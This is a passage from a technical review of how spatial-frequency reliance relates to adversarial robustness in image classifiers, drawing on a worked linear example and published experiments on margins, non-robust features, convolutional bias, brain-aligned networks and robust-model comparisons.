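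Here, ‖w‖ = √(4² + 40²) ≈ 40.2. A perturbation of 0.25 lowers the mean score by about 10.05, from 8 to −2.05, and cuts accuracy to about 23%. About 99% of the perturbation's energy goes into the high band. Under a perturbation of the same size, a classifier that uses only the low band has a mean score of 0.75 and an accuracy of Φ(0.75/0.5), or about 93%. This is about 70 percentage points more accurate than the classifier that uses both bands, though the low-band classifier is about two points less accurate on unperturbed images.

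The low-band classifier does better under attack only when ε is above about 0.07. At ε = 0.05, it scores 97.1%, while the two-band classifier scores 98.3%. The best defence still uses the high band. Maximising the formula at ε = 0.25 gives the high band about 0.42 times the weight of the low band, instead of ten times. The resulting classifier scores 98.1% on unaltered images and 93.8% under attack.

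The advantage also depends on how much class information the low-frequency band contains. The table lists accuracy first without an attack, then with an L2 perturbation of 0.25.

| Low band: mean, s.d. | High band: mean, s.d. | Best ordinary linear classifier | Low band alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.05 | 99.8%, then 23% | 97.7%, then 93% |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.05 | 97.8%, then 0.2% | 57.9%, then 38% |
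| 0.1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 97.8%, then 93% | 57.9%, then 38% |

In the second row, the low band carries little information about the class. A classifier that relies on it alone gets 38% accuracy under attack, which is worse than always guessing the same class. In the third row, the large class difference is in the high band, and the ordinary classifier, which relies mostly on that band, is the robust one. A classifier is robust when it relies on class differences that are large compared with the perturbation budget, whatever their spatial frequency.

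In photographs, the largest possible difference between class means is smaller for fine gratings than for coarse ones. A feature's total variance is σ² + μ², so its class means can't lie further from zero than the square root of that variance. If amplitude falls as 1/f, the limit for a grating at 16 cycles per image is one sixteenth of the limit at 1 cycle. However, finer octaves contain more gratings, and n independent gratings that each separate the classes by m together separate them by m√n. Under an exact 1/f² power law, every octave holds equal energy, so the combined limit is the same for every octave. The power law alone therefore doesn't make the fine octaves fragile.

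Changes in position tend to reduce the differences between classes' average high-frequency features. Shifting a picture by one pixel reverses the finest grating but barely changes the coarsest, so the average fine grating of a class tends towards zero unless its objects line up exactly. A network can avoid this problem by responding to texture wherever it occurs, but it is then no longer a linear classifier of gratings, so the linear example describes it only loosely.

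### Measured margins

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured margins in separate frequency bands. They used the DeepFool attack to look for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction within small blocks of the discrete cosine transform, from low to high frequency. In the invented example, an image at the class mean is 2 units from the boundary along the low band and only 0.2 along the high one. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, had the opposite pattern on ImageNet, with small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, as did a network trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across the spectrum.

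Their explanation is that networks build boundaries only along features that help separate the classes. They tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried class information. The trained network had a median margin of 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 across the other 99 combined. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image. For ImageNet and MNIST, the small margins mostly moved to the high frequencies, so the pattern came largely from the data rather than the architecture. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without the upper frequencies, its margins at those frequencies grew, and it still reached 89.7% test accuracy.

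These results support the general margin argument, since removing useful fine features removed the nearby boundary. They also show that fine detail isn't always the shortest route to another class. But the blocks are small, and an unrestricted attacker can combine many of them. For a linear boundary, 100 blocks with equal margins have a joint margin one tenth that of a single block. High-frequency perturbations can therefore be effective even when each fine block has a large margin on its own.

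### Small differences require steep functions

The margin argument also connects image frequency with response frequency, which is how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes. If two class means are 2μ apart and a score must rise from −1 at one to +1 at the other, its slope must reach at least 1/μ somewhere between them. In the invented example, this minimum slope is 1 for the low band and 10 for the high band.

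The largest slope of a function is its Lipschitz constant, K. If an image's score is at a distance s from the decision threshold, no perturbation with an L2 norm below s/K can change the prediction. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, bounds K using the function's own Fourier transform f̂:

K ≤ ∫ 2π‖ζ‖ · |f̂(ζ)| dζ

Here, ζ is response frequency. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by 2π times its frequency, so high-frequency waves add more slope than low-frequency waves of the same amplitude. A small integral guarantees that the function changes slowly, but a large one doesn't mean it is steep, because the waves may partly cancel. For a two-dimensional Gaussian bump, the bound is about twice the true Lipschitz constant.

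Luo also trained a small convolutional network on low-pass, high-pass and unfiltered versions of CIFAR-10. The network trained on high-pass images had larger input gradients than the one trained on low-pass images. In a further test with a range of cut-offs, networks trained on data with stronger high-frequency content had larger Lipschitz constants. The margin argument predicts this, since a network has to amplify small class differences to separate them.

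The theory doesn't establish the link to image frequency. Luo derives a second bound, on the effect of deleting a frequency from an image, but the proof uses the same variable for image frequency and response frequency. A linear classifier that measures the finest checkerboard pattern is a counterexample, since it has low response frequencies but depends entirely on the highest image frequency.

### Predictive detail that people barely see

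Small class differences matter only if networks learn to use them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that networks do, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low part, inside a disc of radius r in the Fourier plane, and a high part outside it. With r = 12 cycles per image, they found test images for which a trained ResNet-18 classified the low part differently from the original, though the two looked almost identical. The network classified both the original and the high part correctly, though people could barely see the high part. The paper shows eight such images, which is enough to establish that this can happen but not to estimate how often.

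Using high-frequency features can create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose people label an image by its low-frequency part alone, and a network classifies the whole image correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly. Deleting the high-frequency part is then a successful attack, so the network isn't robust on that image at any perturbation budget larger than the distance between the image and its low-frequency part. This result doesn't cover smaller budgets, and it assumes that people don't use the high-frequency part.

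High-frequency content was much less useful on its own. Wang and colleagues trained new networks on either the low- or high-frequency part of each image and tested them on complete CIFAR-10 images, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Radius r (cycles per image) | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
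| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on the high-frequency parts of images fitted 94–99% of their training images, so they found patterns there, but those patterns were almost useless on complete images. The test may understate their value, because complete images contain strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images. Very fine detail also seems to help. In the bottom row, a disc of radius 16 leaves out only the corners of the spectrum, yet the network trained without them scored 77.1%, compared with 85.6% for one trained on complete images.

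Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on correct labels mainly picked up low-frequency patterns at first and used more high-frequency content later. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that no pattern predicted them, the preference for low frequencies disappeared and training took about three times as long. They conclude that networks start with coarse structure because it predicts people's labels best, then add fine detail to gain the remaining accuracy.

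Some techniques that raise accuracy also increased classifiers' use of high frequencies. These included mix-up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations over each batch of training images. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rescaling makes small high-frequency signals easier to pick up. Consistent with this, batch normalization helped less when they trained only on the low-frequency parts of the images, and its benefit shrank as they reduced the cutoff radius.

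In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) selected frequencies with a learned mask instead of a fixed cut-off. They multiplied an image's Fourier coefficients by the mask, which they made as small as possible while keeping the network's loss unchanged. On greyscale images from five ImageNet classes, the network needed very few frequencies. The masked images looked like textures and people couldn't recognise them, but the network performed as well as before. With the opposite mask, people could still recognise the objects, but the network's accuracy dropped by about 45%.

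This is clear evidence that a network can respond to patterns people don't recognise, although the patterns needn't be high-frequency. It is weaker evidence about what the network normally uses, because the algorithm fits the mask to a single image with a known label. The mask has a separate weight for every frequency, so it can emphasise whichever frequencies produce the right answer.

### Smoother convolution filters

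If reliance on high frequencies makes a network fragile, suppressing them inside the network should make it more robust. Smooth convolution filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar, can do this because they respond weakly to fine stripes. This reasoning applies directly only to the first layer, because later layers receive transformed features rather than the image.

Wang and colleagues saw that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network were smoother than those of an ordinary one. They smoothed the filters of trained networks, without retraining, by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, with attack budgets given on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

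| Network | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed (ρ = 1) | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22 percentage points, and at ε = 0.03 the network still scored below the 10% expected from guessing. It made the adversarially trained network less accurate at that budget, the one used in its training, and more accurate only at the larger one. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters don't necessarily make a network robust. They didn't retrain the networks, so the experiment can't show what a network could learn with smooth filters from the start. It does show that suppressing fine detail in the input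 doesn't remove most of an ordinary network's vulnerability.

### Non-robust features

A more general theory describes fragile features without mentioning frequency. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

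E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but not under adversarial perturbation. In the invented two-band example, both features have a usefulness of 0.89 after rescaling. A perturbation of 0.25 lowers the low-frequency feature's usefulness to 0.67, so it remains robustly useful, but lowers the high-frequency feature's to −1.34, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not account for this difference because its loss depends only on unaltered images.

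Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by training on images that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they gave all images from the same original class the same wrong label. In the second case, the features people see consistently indicate the wrong class, so the network must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

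A second experiment used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that mostly contained the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on this set, without adversarial attacks, produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy on the original test images.

Their mathematical model also uses two Gaussian classes and the same weighting rule as the invented example. Robust training leaves the estimated class means unchanged but adds variance in every direction. This increases small variances proportionally more than large ones, so the classifier puts less weight on features like x_H. This corresponds to the drop in relative weight from 10 to about 0.42 in the example.

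The link between non-robust features and high frequencies is an inference, because the relabelling experiments didn't sort the useful signal by frequency. Adversarial perturbations of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tend to be fine-grained, so the useful signal in the relabelled images probably was too. But a small, consistent difference in coarse shading would fit the definition of a non-robust feature equally well.

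Fragile features can also be visible to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. People can see whiskers but don't rely on them alone, while an attacker may need to alter only a network's response to whiskers to fool it. If this is right, removing fine detail would also remove meaningful evidence about the object.

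Other researchers question how much non-robust features explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural image features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such bugs exist, citing perturbations built by Preetum Nakkiran that don't transfer to other networks and can't teach a new network to classify. A defence that removes fragile features from the data wouldn't necessarily remove these blind spots.

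### Small filters and shared weights

The data can't explain everything, because networks trained on the same images differ in the frequencies they use. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and its implicit bias is the tendency of training to find some of these solutions and not others. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues worked this out in 2018 for networks without nonlinearities, whose layers combine into a single weight vector β. With fully connected layers, where every unit receives every input, training favours a β with a small L2 norm. With L convolutional layers whose filters are as wide as the image, it favours a small value of

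(Σₖ |β̂ₖ|^(2/L))^(L/2)

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. This expression rewards concentration on a few frequencies. With L = 2, for example, one frequency with amplitude 1 costs 1, while four with amplitude ½ cost 2, although both have the same energy. The result doesn't determine whether the chosen frequencies are low or high.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* argues that small filters bias a network towards high frequencies. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter that is narrow in space must be broad in frequency. A one-pixel filter, for example, passes all frequencies equally. For linear networks, the paper proves that shrinking each filter concentrates more of the energy of the network's overall weights, β, in high frequencies.

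The uncertainty principle doesn't prevent a network with small filters from using coarse structure, since several small blurs in a row make a wide blur. So the explanation must lie in the solutions that training finds. The paper tested this by adding to CIFAR-10 images a hidden signal that identified their class and occupied only one frequency band. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with L = 3 in the paper's notation. These networks reached about 36–41% accuracy without the signal.

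| Architecture | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-wide filters, shared weights | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Every network used the low-frequency signal, so coarse information was still accessible with small filters. Only the ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere, made nearly full use of the middle and high signals. Networks with small filters but no shared weights gained much less. With L = 1, even the convolutional network reached only 50.0% and 53.6%, so depth strengthened the effect.

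*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, compares the half-power frequencies of adversarial perturbations across five datasets. Small shared filters generally gave finer perturbations than image-wide filters or small filters with separate weights. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the two datasets with little useful high-frequency content, behaved differently. Architecture therefore seems to amplify fine features that the data already contain.

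Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, mostly without convolutions. Caro and colleagues found that, among networks trained on ImageNet, purely convolutional ones had the finest perturbations, transformers had coarser ones, and hybrids fell in between. Smaller patches made a transformer's perturbations finer. In the 2020 version of their paper, they also removed weight sharing from the first layer of transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which made the perturbations coarser still. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports a similar split, in which the attack depends on middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks and on low and middle ones in transformers.

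None of these designs was robust. In the 2020 version, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all 18 networks, from fully connected ones to transformers. The attack was too strong to reveal modest differences in robustness, but the results show that moving the vulnerability to lower frequencies doesn't remove it. Architecture helps explain why perturbations of convolutional networks are fine-grained, but it explains much less about why the networks are vulnerable at all.

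### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit data with simple functions. If relying on high-frequency features makes a classifier fragile, a stronger preference for smooth functions and coarse features might improve robustness. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tested this on CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. For two ResNets, it replaced the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother version. A parameter β controls the smoothness, and β = 1 gives ordinary ReLU. For a vision transformer, it changed a scale factor γ in the normalization layers.

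Lower values of both parameters raised the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity, where "low" means the bottom 25% of the frequency range and "high" means the top 20%. The attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03.

| Network | Setting | Low-to-high sensitivity ratio | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | β = 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% |
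| ResNet-101 | β = 1 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101 | β = 0.7 | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | γ = 1.5 | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% |
| Vision transformer | γ = 0.9 | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% |

All three networks were less accurate under attack at the setting with the stronger low-frequency preference, though ResNet-101 improved slightly at β = 0.9 before getting worse. The same preference improved ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a test set of new photographs from the same classes, from 90.2% to 92.3% as β fell from 1 to 0.7. The paper's explanation, taken from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is that separating adversarial examples requires a more complex boundary than separating ordinary images.

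The attacks may also have been too weak to compare these networks fairly. Ordinary training usually leaves almost no robust accuracy at this budget (0.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiment), yet these networks kept up to 41%. A smoother activation function gives the attacker more informative gradients, so PGD may have come closer to the worst perturbation on the smoother networks. This could also explain why PGD fooled ResNet-50 more often as β dropped to 0.7, even though the network's high-frequency sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.36 and its low-frequency sensitivity barely changed. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, would help show whether the smoother networks are really more fragile or only easier for PGD to attack.

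## Frequency preferences of networks trained to be robust

Li and colleagues found that networks trained on brain recordings, adversarially trained networks and networks trained to withstand corruptions rely more on low frequencies. They consider this a likely reason for the networks' robustness, but later measurements on a larger set of networks only partly fit that explanation.

### Training on mouse and monkey brains

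Neural alignment trains a network so that its internal representations resemble recorded brain activity. Li and colleagues studied two such networks, one aligned with recordings from mice and the other with recordings from monkeys. Both sets of recordings came from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see.

The mouse method comes from Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. They subtracted the average response to all photographs from the response to each photograph i, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a vector eᵢ. The similarity of photographs i and j is Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ. Single responses were very noisy, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the neurons' activity and calculated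 the similarities from its predictions.

They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_task + α · [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of the network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ of mouse V1)]²

The network's Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between its features for the two photographs, and α sets the strength of the term. The loss rises when two photographs produce similar activity in mouse V1 but dissimilar features in the network, or the reverse. At the strongest noise level tested, the mouse-aligned network classified about 50% of images correctly, and an ordinary network about 20%. Training with shuffled similarities, or with similarities from another trained network, also helped, but less, so some of the benefit came from simply having an extra term of this kind.

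The monkey method comes from *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021). A VGG-19 network learns to classify images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images, and to predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons from the same features. Only a few layers separate the features from the predicted responses, so the features must contain most of the information about the neurons.

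Li and colleagues searched for the smallest L∞ perturbation that would change each image's classification to a chosen wrong class. The table gives the mean size of these perturbations, their half-power frequency in cycles per pixel, and the reversal frequency as a fraction of the Nyquist limit.

| Network | Smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
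| ResNet-18, mouse data | 3.09/255 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 2.64/255 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

Both aligned networks were slightly less accurate on clean images and more accurate on corrupted ones, especially noisy ones. In the mouse data, a few principal components accounted for most of the similarity structure, and these components responded to low spatial frequencies. Li and colleagues conclude that the network inherited its low-frequency preference from mouse V1.

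### Why the monkey result fits less well

A shift toward lower frequencies does not explain most of the robustness gained by the monkey-aligned network. Aligning a network with mouse V1 lowered the half-power frequency by 0.126 and raised the smallest perturbation by 1.75/255. At the same rate, the drop of 0.010 in the monkey-aligned network would add only 0.14/255, but the actual gain was 0.71/255, five times as much. Measuring frequency in cycles per image doubles the estimate, because Tiny ImageNet images are twice as wide as CIFAR-10 images, but the result is still less than half the actual gain.

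The reversal frequency fits the low-frequency account better. It fell by 0.157 with mouse data and by 0.050 with monkey data, and the same calculation predicts a gain of 0.56/255. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different architectures and images. Still, the choice of probe largely determines how much of the monkey-aligned network's robustness low-frequency reliance can explain.

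The shift may have been smaller because monkey V1 neurons prefer higher frequencies, relative to the size of the images shown, than mouse V1 neurons do. Li and colleagues took typical preferred frequencies from earlier physiology, 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle in mice and 2.43 in monkeys. The photographs were about 67.5 degrees tall for the mice and 6.7 for the monkeys, so these preferences correspond to 2.7 cycles per image for mice and 16.3 for monkeys. In a 64-pixel image, 16.3 cycles is about half the Nyquist limit, which is too fine to count as coarse layout. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency, and they note that the monkey-aligned network emphasized the salient regions of an image more than control networks did.

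### Pixel similarity instead of mouse data

The mouse recordings may not have been necessary. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the V1 similarities correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with a much simpler measure, the similarity between the photographs' raw pixel values.

Pixel similarity mostly reflects coarse layout. The dot product of two images is a sum over gratings, each contributing roughly the product of its amplitudes in the two images. If power falls as 1/f², so do these products. The number of gratings in the octave around frequency f is proportional to f², but in unrelated photographs their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number, which is proportional to f. The octave's total is therefore proportional to f × 1/f² = 1/f, and each octave contributes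 about half as much as the one below it.

Attias and colleagues replaced the V1 similarities in the loss with pixel similarities. This gave some protection against Gaussian noise and one black-box attack, but not against perturbations made for another network. They then rounded the pixel similarities, usually to 1 if above 0.8, −1 if below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. The resulting networks were about as robust as the mouse-aligned one, and the perturbations that fooled them also contained more low frequencies than those that fooled an ordinary network.

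This result supports a low-frequency explanation of the mouse experiment, because a target that mostly reflects coarse layout reproduced the benefit without any brain data. But the rounded target also trains the network to produce nearly the same features for photographs whose pixels differ slightly, which could make it less sensitive to small perturbations at any frequency. Neither the pixel-based network nor the mouse-aligned one was more robust to SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or one frequency coefficient at a time. A shift towards low frequencies can therefore leave a network just as vulnerable to some attacks.

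### Robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in networks trained without brain data. Most of their CIFAR-10 networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They compared six ordinary networks, seven adversarially trained ones, two trained to withstand corruptions, and two that filter the input before classifying it.

Every robust network had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies generally needed larger perturbations. The robust networks also had lower reversal frequencies and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but the adversarially trained ones did worse on corrupted images than the other robust networks. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that a network can use too few frequencies. They also blurred the input by different amounts to obtain a curve, and most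 of the networks lay close to it, but those trained against corruptions did not.

The ImageNet comparison was smaller, with one ordinary network, two adversarially trained ones and six trained against corruptions, plus networks with blurred inputs. Networks with lower half-power frequencies again tended to have larger minimum perturbations. The corruption-trained and adversarially trained networks both had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary network. The corruption-trained networks were more accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones were less accurate.

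Li and colleagues give two related explanations for this exception. The adversarially trained networks were much less accurate on clean ImageNet images, so their accuracy on corrupted images may not be comparable with the ordinary network's. Adversarial robustness is also harder to achieve on ImageNet, so these networks may not be robust to changes as large as those from common corruptions. They add that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency.

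### Perturbations after adversarial training

Yin and colleagues had earlier compared the perturbations PGD finds before and after adversarial training. They averaged the Fourier amplitudes of all perturbations that caused a mistake. The amplitudes were spread fairly evenly across frequencies for the ordinary network, but after adversarial training they were concentrated at low frequencies and resembled the spectrum of natural images.

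The invented two-band classifier from the previous section shows how adversarial training could cause such a shift. An L2 attack perturbs each band in proportion to its weight. The most robust linear classifier gave the high band 0.42 times the weight of the low band instead of ten times, so the high band's share of the perturbation's energy falls from 99% to 0.42²/(1 + 0.42²), or about 15%. In this example, training against an attack makes the perturbations coarser, but this doesn't show that coarse features would make a network robust without that training.

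Adversarial training also made the network more sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images with an L2 norm of 8. The noise was confined to a 3 × 3 square of coefficients around frequency zero, which allows at most one cycle per image along each axis. The adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. A network that relies more on coarse layout is more likely to make errors when noise damages that layout.

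### The tuning of units inside robust networks

Perturbation spectra describe a network's overall response, but researchers can also measure the frequency that each unit responds to most strongly. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) tested units as a physiologist would test neurons, by showing networks small striped patches with ten spatial frequencies, ten orientations and ten stripe positions. In each network, they examined the layer whose activity best predicted recordings from macaque V1. They scored how closely the distribution of preferred frequencies in that layer matched the distribution in macaque V1, with higher scores for closer matches.

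Adversarial training raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 0.763 to 0.817 and that of a ResNet-18 from 0.771 to 0.790. These changes are small, since the standard deviation across 1,000 simulated experiments was between 0.03 and 0.04. The robust networks had more units that preferred what Kong and colleagues call "middle" frequencies, about 3 cycles per degree, or 19 cycles per image at the paper's assumed viewing distance. Many units in the robust networks still preferred the top frequency band, around 56 cycles per image.

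Across 40 networks, the frequency score correlated with accuracy under attack at R = 0.544, so a linear fit to the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in that accuracy. How well a network predicted the activity of V1 neurons correlated more strongly with accuracy under attack, at R = 0.772, or about 60% of the variation. As with the monkey-aligned network, similarity to V1 seems to involve more than preferred frequency. The networks also had many different architectures, which can affect both frequency tuning and robustness.

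### Forty-eight versions of one network

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) held architecture constant by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Fifteen were from an adversarial training series, including one with a perturbation budget of zero. The others were trained with methods such as data augmentation, which alters the training images, or newer training recipes.

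Low-frequency bias here means a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, averaged over four filters that keep the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the frequency range along each axis. High-frequency bias is the equivalent ratio for high-pass filtered images. These ratios measure how well a network can classify with one part of the spectrum alone, which isn't quite the same as how much it depends on that part in a complete image.

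Low-frequency bias correlated with robust accuracy under PGD, but across all 48 networks it had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on ordinary images, corrupted images, or sketches and other artistic versions of the same objects. High-frequency bias correlated positively with accuracy on all of these and negatively with robust accuracy. Only networks with almost no high-frequency bias reached the highest robust accuracy.

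The table shows some of their results. The percentages in brackets, calculated from their figures, give the share of clean accuracy each network kept. AugMix and DeepAugment are data augmentation methods.

| Training | Low-frequency bias | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 76.2% | 41.1% (54%) | 18.4% (24%) |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 0.5/255 | 0.73 | 73.7% | 40.1% (54%) | 65.1% (88%) |
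| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.74 | 72.0% | 38.8% (54%) | 66.4% (92%) |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 0.75 | 63.9% | 33.7% (53%) | 61.2% (96%) |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.78 | 54.5% | 28.8% (53%) | 52.6% (96%) |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 77.5% | 50.8% (65%) | 31.0% (40%) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 75.8% | 59.5% (79%) | 40.4% (53%) |

These figures support Li and colleagues' explanation of why adversarially trained networks do poorly on ImageNet-C. Their accuracy on corrupted images fell almost exactly in proportion to their accuracy on clean ones. Their greater low-frequency bias gave them no overall advantage. AugMix produced the same bias as adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, but its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 12 percentage points higher.

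The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had the strongest low-frequency bias of all 48, but it was much less robust to PGD attacks than any of the adversarially trained networks in the table. It also had one of the highest high-frequency biases, so a network can become better at using coarse structure while still using fine detail.

Gavrikov and Keuper report that more low-frequency bias first helps and then harms the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. The bracketed figures suggest that the decline comes from falling clean accuracy, because the share of correct predictions that survived the attack didn't fall. The bias is also calculated by dividing by clean accuracy, so it can rise even if a network gets worse on filtered images. Multiplying the two columns gives the average accuracy on low-pass images, which is about 48% for the ordinary network and 43% for the one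 trained with a budget of 8/255, even though the second network has the higher bias.

The attack's step size of 2/255 was four times its budget of 0.5/255, so each step pushed the change to nearly every pixel value to the limit of the budget, and PGD couldn't make finer adjustments. A better attack might lower these accuracies, particularly for networks without adversarial training.

Gavrikov and Keuper also repeated critical-band masking, with more images and an adjustment for networks that do badly at low contrast. They found no correlation between the channel's centre frequency and any benchmark. This is weak evidence against a link, because the fitted centres were unstable. For adversarial training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the centres were about 46, 115 and 33 cycles per image respectively, and 115 is above the Nyquist limit of 112.

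Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, cite Gavrikov and Keuper's study as evidence that several assumptions about such biases don't hold for robustness. That is a fair reading of the results on corruptions, but the study found a correlation between low-frequency bias and robustness to adversarial attacks.

### What these correlations can show

A strong correlation can come entirely from differences between training methods. Suppose half of a set of networks are ordinary and half are adversarially trained. Within each group, low-frequency reliance has no relationship with robustness. If the groups' averages differ by d within-group standard deviations on both measures, the correlation across the whole set is

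r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

With d = 4, r is 0.8, even though a network's low-frequency reliance would not help predict its robustness once its training method was known. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set consists mostly of two such groups, and Kong and colleagues compared 26 ordinary networks with 14 robust ones. Adding more adversarially trained networks doesn't solve the problem, because their shared training method may change both low-frequency reliance and robustness.

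These correlations can still rule out simple claims. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix shows that classifying well from low frequencies isn't enough for high adversarial robustness. The monkey-aligned network shows that robustness can improve with almost no change in half-power frequency. The most robust networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's set all had almost no high-frequency bias, which is consistent with robustness requiring less use of fine detail. But those networks were all adversarially trained, so their weak high-frequency bias could also be a side effect of that training.

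Correlations also can't separate the effects of frequency bands that change together. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that, in a set of networks aligned with human brain activity, robustness rose with perturbation energy both below 3.5 and between 28 and 56 cycles per image. To find out whether either band was responsible, the researchers had to train new networks to rely on each band.

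## Filters before and inside the network

The simplest way to make a network rely on low frequencies is to filter out the high ones, either from the image before it enters the network or from the feature maps inside the network. A feature map records how strongly one learned filter responds at each position.

### Cleaning the input

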